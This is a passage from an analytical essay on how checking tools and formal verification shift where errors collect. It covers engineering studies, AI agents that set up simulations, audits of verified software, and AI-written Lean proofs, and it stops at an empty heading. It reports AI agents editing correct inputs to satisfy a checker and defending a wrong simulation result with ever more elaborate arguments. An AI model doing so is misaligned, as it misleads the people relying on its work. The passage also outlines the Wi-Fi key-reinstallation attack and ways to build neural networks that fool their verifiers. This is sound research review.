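Swedish engineers who worked from the same drawings, mostly with the same kind of software, designed trusses weighing from 20 to 50 tons. The spread probably came mostly from differences in what the engineers entered or in their design decisions, rather than from the software, since working programs given the same bars, supports and loads will find practically the same forces. A truss may be heavy only because its engineer was cautious, so the range of weights doesn't show how many of the designs were unsafe.

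Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015), in *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, gave 16 Swedish structural engineers a fairly well-defined task. It included a load takedown (adding up the loads that each part of a building passes to the parts below). Their results still varied considerably. In a separate survey of 17 experienced engineers, some assumptions were on the unsafe side, such as the length over which a beam could buckle, which the designers at Hartford also misjudged.

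The US Food and Drug Administration ran a larger comparison on fluid flow, because manufacturers use simulations to design devices that carry blood. Stewart, Paterson and colleagues write in *Assessment of CFD Performance in Simulations of an Idealized Medical Device* that nobody had proved such simulations could demonstrate a device's safety. The test device was a tube 12 mm wide with a throat 4 mm wide and 40 mm long. The throat has a ninth of the tube's cross-sectional area, so fluid moves nine times as fast there, and under some conditions the flow damages blood cells. Twenty-eight groups from around the world simulated the flow at five rates without seeing the measurements.

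At the lowest flow rate the flow is laminar, meaning smooth, and many of the groups got satisfactory results. At one of the higher rates, only two groups matched the measured velocity along the centre of the tube. The geometry was the same in both cases, but few computers can follow every eddy in turbulent flow, so most groups used simplified equations for the average flow and had to choose a turbulence model to represent the eddies. This suggests that modelling choices caused much of the disagreement, though some may have arisen because turbulent flow also needs a finer mesh. The measurements were uncertain too. For flow between laminar and turbulent, the uncertainty in velocity was still about 15% after laboratories working with the real nozzle had carefully matched their conditions.

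Structural engineers have held similar contests with concrete. Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear behaviour of thick slabs*, describe a 4 m thick strip of slab they built at the University of Toronto and loaded until it failed. Collins and Bentz had invited engineers to predict its strength, and received 66 entries. The test showed that the 2014 American concrete code, which most engineers would trust, can give dangerously high estimates of strength for very thick slabs without shear reinforcement. A program that applied the code's formula perfectly would give the same estimates. The Norwegian code's formula likewise gave a dangerously high estimate for the Sleipner wall.

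In a later contest at the University of California, Berkeley, 59 people predicted the strength of another very large beam. The winner, Lawrence Burkett, worked out the forces in a spreadsheet and then used a specialised program written by Bentz. His prediction was 2.7% too high for the half of the beam without stirrups and 9.8% too low for the half with them. A winner's accuracy is weak evidence that his method is the best, because if 66 people guessed at random between half and twice the true strength, two or three would land within 3% of it. *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* adds that the Toronto and Berkeley tests confirmed the effects of size and stirrups only for beams of the same concrete and steel.

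A third contest used four slab strips that were pulled lengthwise while loaded from above. *Predicting the responses of reinforced concrete slab strips subjected to axial tension* concludes that modelling a cracked slab of this kind is still a significant challenge, even for experienced researchers.

These comparisons show that competent people build different models of the same thing, but they do not test the growth effect. None of them compared engineers who relied on software with similar engineers who did not, so the same people might have disagreed just as much without software.

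### People given a faulty tool

For *When calculators lie* (2019), LaCour, Cantú and Davis programmed an on-screen calculator to display wrong answers to some questions. They told the students that they were testing a tutoring program. In the first of three studies, 120 students had the faulty calculator and another 120 had a working one. The faulty calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six questions. One of these asked for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator displayed 60 instead of 52.

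The researchers counted students as suspicious if they retyped the whole calculation or entered the right answer despite the display. Few did either, so the second study, with 120 new students, raised the error to 120%, which made the grandmother 114. It also added two answers that broke basic rules, a positive product with a minus sign and a product of two numbers below 1 that came out above 3. The third study repeated the second with 122 students and offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card.

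| Correct answer | Suspicious users, first study (15% error) | Second study (120% error) | Third study (120% error and a prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| 563.83 | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| 63, displayed as −63 | Not asked | 58% | 39% |
| 0.45, displayed as 3.45 | Not asked | 26% | 38% |

(These percentages come from the paper's counts. Two of the percentages printed in the paper do not match them.)

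Even these figures may overstate how well the students did. The calculator repeated its error however often they typed the question, so a student who rechecked could still submit the wrong answer. Engineers face the same problem when they rerun a program on a faulty model.

Students with better general number skills were more likely to notice the errors in all three studies. In the second and third, students were also more likely to notice them when the question described a real situation instead of presenting bare arithmetic. When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, they found that the larger error made no clear difference overall, but raised suspicion among students whose question was about something real, such as a grandmother's age. A four-second delay before each answer, which might have given students time to estimate, had no effect. The prize did not increase suspicion either,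 although students who were offered it did better on the other mathematics questions.

In one further question, which involved no faulty output, students had to simplify −5.25². By convention this means the negative of 5.25², or about −27.6. Only 7 of 120 students got it right in the second study and 9 of 122 in the third. Most of the others multiplied 5.25 by itself correctly and then decided that the answer was positive. Some typed −5.25 × −5.25, which the calculator evaluated correctly, but that was not the expression they had been given. This sign error is the closest the experiment came to a modelling error, and far more students made it than accepted most of the faulty outputs.

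Every student had a calculator, so the experiment shows how rarely people question a tool but not whether they would have made fewer conceptual errors without it. Three studies of nursing students come closer to testing that. Nurses have to set up a dosage calculation correctly as well as do the arithmetic, and a student can get either part wrong. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a review, summarises the results:

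- Shockley and colleagues found that calculators went with fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones, which is the pattern the growth effect predicts.
- Tarnow and West repeated the study with first-semester students and found no significant difference.
- Grugnetti and colleagues randomly assigned second-year students to work with or without a calculator. Those with one did slightly better overall, by a margin that could be due to chance, but no better on the conceptual problems.

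Together, these results give little support to the growth effect. They suggest that the tool does not affect conceptual errors, which is enough to produce the share effect.

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for oneself, gives clearer evidence that people stop checking. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an aid that usually told them when a gauge needed attention, and others had only the gauges. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it caught 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable. In later work, the same researchers found that people made fewer of these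 errors if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or accuracy.

This is a small example of the growth effect, because the events the aid missed were easy to see and students missed them more often when they had the aid. The aid could still be worth having. If people respond to every event it reports, they miss 41% of the events it doesn't report, while people working alone miss 3% of all events. The two groups do equally well overall if the aid reports about 93% of events, and people with the aid do better if it reports more. However, watching a gauge is much simpler than questioning a structural model, so the drop in detection may not be the same size in engineering offices.

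### AI systems that build the model

Engineers can now ask an AI system to set up a simulation from a written description. The AI writes the input files, runs the program and fixes any errors that stop it running. The AI therefore makes the modelling assumptions, and the program's error messages reveal only some of the AI's mistakes.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) sorts the errors by how easily people can detect them. A benign error does little harm. For example, a time step half as long as requested only slows the simulation. With a silent error, the run finishes and the results look plausible but mean something other than what the user thinks. The same prompt could lead to a flawless simulation on one run and a silent error on another. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) adds that an AI system may combine settings that are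 each valid but make no physical sense together, or assign the right material to the wrong region. The system's corrections can also break parts of the input that were working.

The success rate of AI-built simulations depends on whether researchers count all those that run or only those that give accurate answers. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) scored the two separately. Its FoamBench section has 110 basic tasks in OpenFOAM, a free program for simulating fluid flow. The best system used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an AI model from 2024, and could look up similar cases and revise its files after an error. About 92 of its 110 simulations ran, but only 37 of those gave an acceptable answer, so roughly 60% of the simulations that ran were wrong. On 16 harder tasks written by experts, 10 simulations ran and 4 were right.

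By 2026 newer models had almost closed the gap on the basic tasks. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) gave the 110 tasks to Claude Opus 4.6 in an ordinary coding tool that let it run programs and read error messages. It solved 106 when it had to read a relevant tutorial first, and 89 with no tutorial.

This result does not establish near-perfect modelling, because FoamBench's basic tasks are variations on OpenFOAM's own tutorials, which supply many of the modelling decisions. The pass mark is also lenient. Somasekharan and colleagues accepted a squared error of up to 10%, which allows a typical error of about 32% (the square root of 0.1) of the size of the correct values.

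The results were much worse on *FEABench* (2025), a set of 15 hand-checked problems for the commercial program COMSOL. The system has to choose the boundary conditions and material properties, then calculate one number to within 10%. The best models that Shi and Zhang tested solved 5 of the 15. Fifteen problems are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but these models were far from reliable on this kind of task.

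Most benchmarks would not reveal such a gap. Of those Shi and Zhang surveyed, only FoamBench and FEABench check results numerically. The others test whether the simulation runs, sometimes with another AI model judging the output. In some configurations on FoamBench, an AI judge's score differed from the numerical check by about 20 percentage points. Shi and Zhang also describe failures in which the AI copied every setting from a tutorial and missed a boundary condition implied by the request. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's software made a similar mistake.

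### Reading the physics from the file

A wrong final number doesn't show which assumption caused it. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the assumptions directly. They used MOOSE, a free finite element program whose input file lists each term of the equations and each boundary condition separately. Their checking program reads the list, works out which problem the file describes, and compares it with an expert's version, without running the simulation or using an AI model to judge the file.

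They first tested the checker on the experts' own files. It accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged, such as renaming a variable. Of 1,313 changes that altered the physics, it flagged 1,286, left 27 undecided and accepted none.

They then asked AI models for 220 simulations and examined the files that ran:

| AI model | Files that ran | Wrong physics | Every check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
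| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The checker could not decide about the remaining files. Of the 180 wrong files from the first three models, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition, and some had both. In one example, a chemical spreads around a hole whose wall should let nothing through, but the file describes a wall that absorbs the chemical. The program still converges and draws a smooth, plausible picture, much as a program would for the beam with the wrong ends.

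Most of these errors affected the results. Song and colleagues solved a subset of the simulations and compared the answers with the experts'. Of 63 files with wrong physics, 56 gave answers more than 1% off, compared with 6 of the 48 files that passed every check. The median error among the files with wrong physics was almost twice the size of the correct answer.

The percentages probably overstate how often a careful user would get a wrong simulation. Each AI model had one attempt with no feedback, and the GPT models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The comparison was also literal, so the checker flagged a correct file that used different units. The experts made modelling errors too, and during the project the researchers corrected 38 terms in 34 of the 220 reference files (about 15%).

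Writing down the assumptions first did not help much. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra had to state the problem formally before writing the file. GPT-5.4 did the task with and without this step. Of its files that ran, 59% had wrong physics without the formal statement and 57% had wrong physics with it. The files written with the statement also went through an automatic clean-up, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result fits the earlier caution about letting one author write both the specification and the program.

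### A reliable checker with the wrong specification

Song and colleagues also tested whether their checker could help AI models correct their own files. Each model extracted a formal specification from the request, wrote a file, and had one chance to revise it. In one version, the model itself compared the file with the specification. In another, it received the checker's report of the same comparison. The researchers scored the revised files by how many checks they passed against the expert's version, giving more weight to more serious checks.

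Three of the seven models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna) produced files that scored 2 to 5 points lower out of 100 with the report than with the self-check. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B produced files that scored about 2 points higher with the report. The other two models showed no clear difference.

The harm came from errors in the specifications. In 28 of the 35 cases where GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse after the report, the checker correctly reported that the file disagreed with the specification, the model changed the file to match, and the change introduced new errors because the specification was wrong. This never happened with GPT-5.4 mini after the self-check. An ordinary test of whether the files ran would have missed the damage, since slightly more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report than after the self-check.

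When the researchers corrected the specifications a third at a time, the report became more useful at each step. Once they had fixed all the correctable errors, the report beat the self-check for all three models it had previously harmed.

Unlike the FoamBench and FEABench results, this experiment is relevant to the growth effect because it compares the same starting files with and without a reliable checker. The checker sometimes increased the number of modelling errors because the AI models changed correct assumptions to pass it. In the office example, the cause was instead a dropped hand check. The average effect was small, and its direction depended on the AI model and the quality of the specification.

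Asking an AI system to defend its assumptions does not replace a correct specification. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes an agent that left out part of a model of how a layer forms on a surface. In the agent's simulation, the layer was almost complete within half a second, when it should have taken on the order of 100 seconds. When challenged, the agent gave a physical argument for its result, and further challenges led to more elaborate arguments for the same wrong conclusion.

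AI systems are better at noticing when two parts of a document disagree. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) examined four defects in a written guide that AI agents followed to build a simulation. The agents caught a boundary condition with the wrong sign, because the guide stated it correctly elsewhere, and a statement of units that conflicted with a formula. They missed a correction factor that the guide left out of every formula, example and calculated number. They also missed a defect that broke a conservation law, although its effects were visible in the results. The research team resolved the errors the agents missed by comparing the simulation with a COMSOL model, which they treated as correct. The comparison worked because the COMSOL model did not depend on the guide.

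## Audits of formally verified software

If the first of the four predictions is right, people who search formally verified programs for bugs should find very few in the proved code and most in the specifications and at the interfaces with unverified code. Several teams have done such searches since 2011 and recorded where each bug was, so their results are the most direct test of the share effect.

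### Three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service continues when one of them crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent, and programmers find these protocols notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved the protocol code correct. They spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, partly with a fuzzer, a program that disturbs a system with unusual inputs or faults. They found 16 bugs:

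| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer joining the verified code to the operating system | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read would return a client's whole request, and crashed when it got only part |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool overlooked a crash of the prover and reported success |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
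| Protocol code | 0 | |

One of the 11 bugs in the joining layer broke Chapar's main promise, causal consistency, which means that nobody should see an effect without its cause. Three clients, A, B and C, use different servers:

1. Client A sets an entry called "key" to "NA" and then changes it to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and sets a second entry, "key-effect", to "Reply".
3. C's server receives these updates and applies them in the right order.
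4. The network delivers the packet with A's first update again. C's server applies it a second time, which changes "key" back to "NA".
5. Client C reads "Reply" in the second entry but "NA" in the first, so it sees the reply without the request.

Before applying an update, the server checked that it had already applied every update that should come first, but an old update always passes that check. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but Chapar sent its updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, duplicate or reorder packets. In the requirements formula, the deduction was valid but W was false. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties stated in their model, and suggested several fixes, such as not using UDP.

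Another of the 11 bugs was in code that a tool had generated from verified code. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a second server ran out of memory while listing everything the first had missed, and crashed. The proof covered the contents of the list but not the memory needed to build it.

The worst tool failure combined two bugs. IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The tool that ran the verification stopped reading the output before the crash message, so it approved any program, including one that asserted something false. Both bugs were in the checking software, but outside the part that reasons about proofs.

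To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of the property did not include filtering duplicates. Neither of the two specification bugs made the existing systems misbehave, but either could have allowed a later mistake to pass verification.

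Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in everyday use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and every system had at least one. They warn against comparing the raw counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Protocol bugs were also only about 2% of the total, so a sample of 16 bugs would probably include none even without verification. A fairer comparison uses only the parts that most resemble the prototypes (communication, recovery, logging and the protocol), where 12 of 58 bugs, or 21%, were in the protocol. At that rate, there is about an 8% chance that none of the 11 bugs found in the running prototypes would be in the protocols. The team also searched specifically for protocol bugs for months and found none, which is better evidence that verification worked.

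Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Verified code can fail only if the developers make a mistake in the program and a matching one in the specification or the verifier, but a single mistake in the joining layer is enough to cause a failure.

### CompCert

The earlier search, published in 2011, allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same tests on verified and unverified software. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a compiler for the language C whose developers have proved that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. The developers of Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for any compiler whose version gave a different answer from the rest. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in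 LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used.

Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. In one case, a program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is true, but the compiled program returned false. Wrongly treating both numbers as unsigned would give this result, because −1 would then be read as about 4.3 billion.

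Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the processor. In some cases the compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which did not fit into the 16 bits available for it. The model omitted this limit because CompCert's developers had expected the next program in the chain to catch such numbers. It did, so the false model did no harm.

Every other compiler tested had bugs in its middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but Csmith found none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to some of the front end, partly in response to the reports. By early 2011, the new version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no bugs that produced wrong code. Proofs can therefore be extended to more of a compiler, which leaves fewer bugs in the unproved parts.

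### A library that AI agents wrote and proved

By 2026, AI systems could produce verified software. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. A program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

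kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for its faults by another AI agent, based on Claude. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and found no memory error in the verified code.

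It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses, which is separate from the kernel that checks proofs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps around to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which the agents had not verified. The parser accepted the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

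The 105 million runs are limited evidence for the proofs, because the fuzzers tested for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output. Lean also prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, whether or not the program has been proved correct. The agent, which had no information about the proofs, attributed the results to Lean's type system.

### The libcrux dispute

Auditors and developers do not always agree on which code counts as verified. *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (Symbolic Software, 2026) quotes marketing from Cryspen, which makes the cryptographic library libcrux, that offered "the highest level of assurance". *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. In another, a counter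 could pass its maximum and return to zero. The program would then encrypt two messages with the same key and the same number, which can reveal their contents.

Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He acknowledged two bugs, one of them his own, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He described a similar pattern in HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from verified sources and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the unverified C, though he gave no exact count.

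Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) answered the same day by reporting three errors in the specifications and proofs, and Kobeissi later added a fourth. One of them concerns rounding in ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing, then discards the remainder. ML-KEM's compression step divides by 3,329, so the specification correctly added 1,664. The decompression step can divide by 1,024, which requires adding 512, but the specification also added 1,664 there. As a result, decompressing 0 gave 1 instead of 0.

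The program itself used the right number. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, but Cryspen's build was set to accept the relevant module without checking it, even though a status page listed it as verified. The build also skipped slow proofs by default, which hid a false statement that a 12-bit number always fits into one bit. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen reruns its verification whenever the code changes, but Symbolic Software found no automatic run that included the slow proofs.

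Bhargavan's statement is defensible if it refers only to running code, since Symbolic Software did not show verified code giving a wrong result. But a customer who relied on the status page would have trusted proofs that nobody had checked. These failures to run the checker are evidence that people may trust the label "verified" without knowing what it covers. They are poor examples of errors that collect because checking is nearly perfect.

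Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's work with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they managed these failures, including how systematically they documented the limits of the proofs, whether they ran the proofs automatically and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. A later paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), presents five programs that contain security flaws but pass their tests and go through Cryspen's translation tool without a warning. The flaws can be missed because the version given to the prover can differ from the original or leave out something important.

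### Ordinary bugs and false assumptions

Put together, the four searches give a rough count of where the bugs were:

| | Verified code that broke its specification | Specifications, models and proofs | Checking tools and runtime | Unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

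(The CompCert row omits a handful of crashes whose location Csmith's developers did not give. Verdi's memory failure is counted under unverified code, as Fonseca and colleagues classed it.)

The first column fits the prediction, but 27 of the 39 bugs were in unverified code and only eight were in specifications, models or proofs. Many of the 27 were ordinary programming mistakes, and some were in parts that the proofs did not rely on, such as lean-zip's archive parser. More verification could remove such mistakes, as it did in CompCert's front end, but it would not supply a requirement that everyone had forgotten. The claim that errors collect in the modelling assumptions therefore holds for these programs only if those assumptions include that all the surrounding code works.

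The audits provide little evidence about the growth effect, because none of them recorded how carefully the developers tested the unverified parts or how many bugs those parts would have had without the proofs. A set of ML-KEM tests that Symbolic Software (2026) published in March gives no sign that verification had made libcrux worse. libcrux passed all 54 tests that could be run on it. Eight other libraries also failed none, though most were given fewer tests, and four failed between two and six. Cryspen had merged several fixes by then, which may have helped, but the result is still some evidence in its favour because Symbolic Software is its main critic.

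### The Wi-Fi proof that left out installing the key

The security flaw found in Wi-Fi in 2017 is a purer case of a false picture of the world, because the proof was about the design of a protocol and no program had to contain a mistake. The protocol, WPA2, protects most Wi-Fi connections. In 2005 researchers published proof sketches for its central exchange of messages, the four-way handshake. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe how it works and how an attacker can abuse it:

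1. The router and the laptop exchange random numbers, and each combines them with the Wi-Fi password to calculate the same secret key.
2. The router sends a third message, which tells the laptop to install the key. The laptop does so, sets its packet counter to 0 and sends a confirmation.
3. The laptop begins to encrypt data, using the key together with the counter, which goes up by one for each packet.
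4. An attacker within range has blocked the confirmation. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
5. The laptop installs the same key a second time and sets the counter back to 0, so it encrypts new packets with combinations of key and counter that it has already used.

The key and the counter together determine a stream of bits that hides the contents of a packet. If two packets share a stream, an attacker who can guess the contents of one can work out the stream and read the other. With some versions of the encryption, the attacker can also forge packets.

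The proof showed that the key stays secret and that the laptop and router can confirm each other's identity. Both remain true during the attack, so the attack does not contradict the proof. The mathematical model did not describe when a device installs the key, so it could not represent installing the same key twice. In his talk *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017), who discovered the flaw, notes that researchers had also proved the encryption method secure, but nobody had proved that it was secure in combination with the key exchange.

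Vanhoef came across the problem while rereading Wi-Fi code to check a claim for a different paper. He noticed the instruction that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. For more than a decade, nobody had found an attack on the handshake apart from guessing the password. The proof may have discouraged people from looking, which would be a form of the growth effect, or the flaw may have been hard to see in a standard of more than 3,000 pages.

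The first repairs also relied on informal argument, and in 2018 Vanhoef and a colleague found ways around them. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included key installation, repeated messages and devices' power-saving sleep mode. They also dropped the usual assumption of perfect encryption, so that the modelled attacker could exploit a repeated counter. The model reproduced the known attacks, and they used an automatic prover to show that certain later countermeasures stop them. This model fixed the fault in the old one, but researchers knew what to include only because someone had already broken the protocol.

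### Neural networks and exact arithmetic

A similar omission affects proofs about neural networks. An image classifier is robust at a given image if it gives the same answer for every other image within a chosen distance. Some verifiers can prove this, but nearly all of them model the network as calculating with exact numbers. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every step. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0 if the computer does the addition first and 1 if it does the subtraction first.

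*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit this difference. Jia and Rinard dimmed an image until a verifier only just certified it, then searched the surrounding images for one that rounding errors would push into another class. They found images that the network misclassified, although the verifier had certified that there were none.

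More precise verification does not solve the problem, because it still describes the network in exact arithmetic rather than the one in use. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a hidden part that detects the order or precision of the computer's operations and changes the network's answers only on certain machines. Every verifier they tested missed this behaviour.

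In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) investigated how much this matters for an honestly trained network, using a formally verified certifier that he had helped to develop. The certifier compares the top class's lead over the next class with the most that a small change to the image could reduce that lead. Suppose the top class scores 5 and the next 3, a lead of 2. If the lead can fall by at most 4 for each unit of distance, a change of 0.3 can reduce it by at most 1.2. This is less than 2, so the certifier approves the image. It does this calculation without rounding.

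Murray ran three searches for false certificates on three networks:

| Network and images | Distance certified | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, images chosen close to the dividing line between classes | About 0.00000004 to 0.000002 | 30 for each network, after which he stopped |
| Ordinary networks, ordinary test images | 0.141 to 0.3, the usual distances | None |
| Networks with altered weights, ordinary test images | 0.141 to 0.3 | 24, 204 and 370 |

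In the third search, Murray took the role of an attacker who controls the network. For the first network, he added a million to each value in the last hidden layer and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. With exact numbers, the two changes almost completely cancel, and the certifier's calculation hardly changes. But 32-bit numbers near a million come in steps of 1/16, so 0.29 and 0.34 both become 0.3125 when a computer adds a million and then subtracts it. These rounding errors made the altered network's output about a million times less accurate, but it still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The 24 false certificates were 0.25% of those issued for this network. For the worst of the three networks, 7.9% of certificates were false. The true numbers may be higher because the search could miss cases.

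The false assumption therefore did no harm for ordinary networks at the distances people care about, but it did once somebody set out to exploit it. This fits the prediction that a search will find a model's gaps more often than chance would, although Murray made these gaps deliberately and an optimiser would have to come across them.

Murray calculates an upper limit on the rounding error and requires the network's lead to exceed that as well. The new certifier rejected every certificate he had shown to be false. It lost few valid ones except on one set of colour images, where measuring the network's actual rounding error beforehand recovered most of the loss. He developed the proofs behind it with AI systems and checked the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements himself. The certifier that runs on real networks is a separate Python program, which nobody has formally verified.

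## AI-written proofs and the statements they prove

Mathematicians now face Murray's division of work, in which AI systems help with the proofs and a person checks the statements, on a much larger scale. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and published the result on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at a line a second without a break.

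In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of text, so a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the statement and the definitions it depends on.

### Reading the statement

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) is zero only when the real part of s is ½. The hypothesis matters because the zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

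Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis in a single definition. In words, for every complex number s, if

1. ζ(s) = 0,
2. s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number, and
3. s is not 1,

then the real part of s is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the second and third conditions one at a time and proves the consequences in Lean. The second condition excludes the "trivial zeros". Without it the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. Nobody could prove that version, so the error would be noticed in the same way as the one in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed the variables to be zero.

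The third condition excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, which is about −0.977, partly because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it lacked this condition, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since the value is not 0, the versions with and without the condition are provably equivalent in Lean.

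A mistake that leaves the statement true would be harder to notice, as with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem restricted to multiples of four. If the definition began "for every real number s" instead of "for every complex number s", it would leave out the nontrivial zeros, which are the subject of the hypothesis. The only real zeros of the zeta function are the trivial ones, so no real s would meet all three conditions and the statement would be true. Mathematicians have known how to prove that version for well over a century.

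Alpöge's release also proves similar statements about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Two of these statements apply only where the real part of s is greater than 0 and less than 1. Changing "greater than" to "at least" would make both false, because some L-functions have zeros where the real part is exactly 0. Altogether, a reader has about twenty lines to check.

Those lines depend on everything Mathlib uses to define the zeta function, complex numbers and so on. Mathlib's definitions have human reviewers and many users, so a serious mistake in them is unlikely. People also wrote the statement before the proof existed, so the two do not share an author whose misconception could affect both.

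Other theorems require much more reading. The Xena post of 12 November, in which Buzzard explained how to judge AI-written Lean code, gives two examples:

| Theorem | Lines needed to state it, beyond Mathlib | Who has checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 | Nobody that Buzzard had met |
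| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 | Still under review when he wrote |

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that gives a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The company Axiom proved it in Lean, using definitions from a library that AI systems had written. Buzzard thought the strongest evidence that the definitions were correct was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem with them.

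This is real evidence, but only against some errors. If someone had defined a sporadic group incorrectly, the true group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But if a definition were so broad that one entry covered groups it should not, the theorem would be easier to prove, so a successful proof is little evidence against such errors.

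### Certifying 17 million lines in a day

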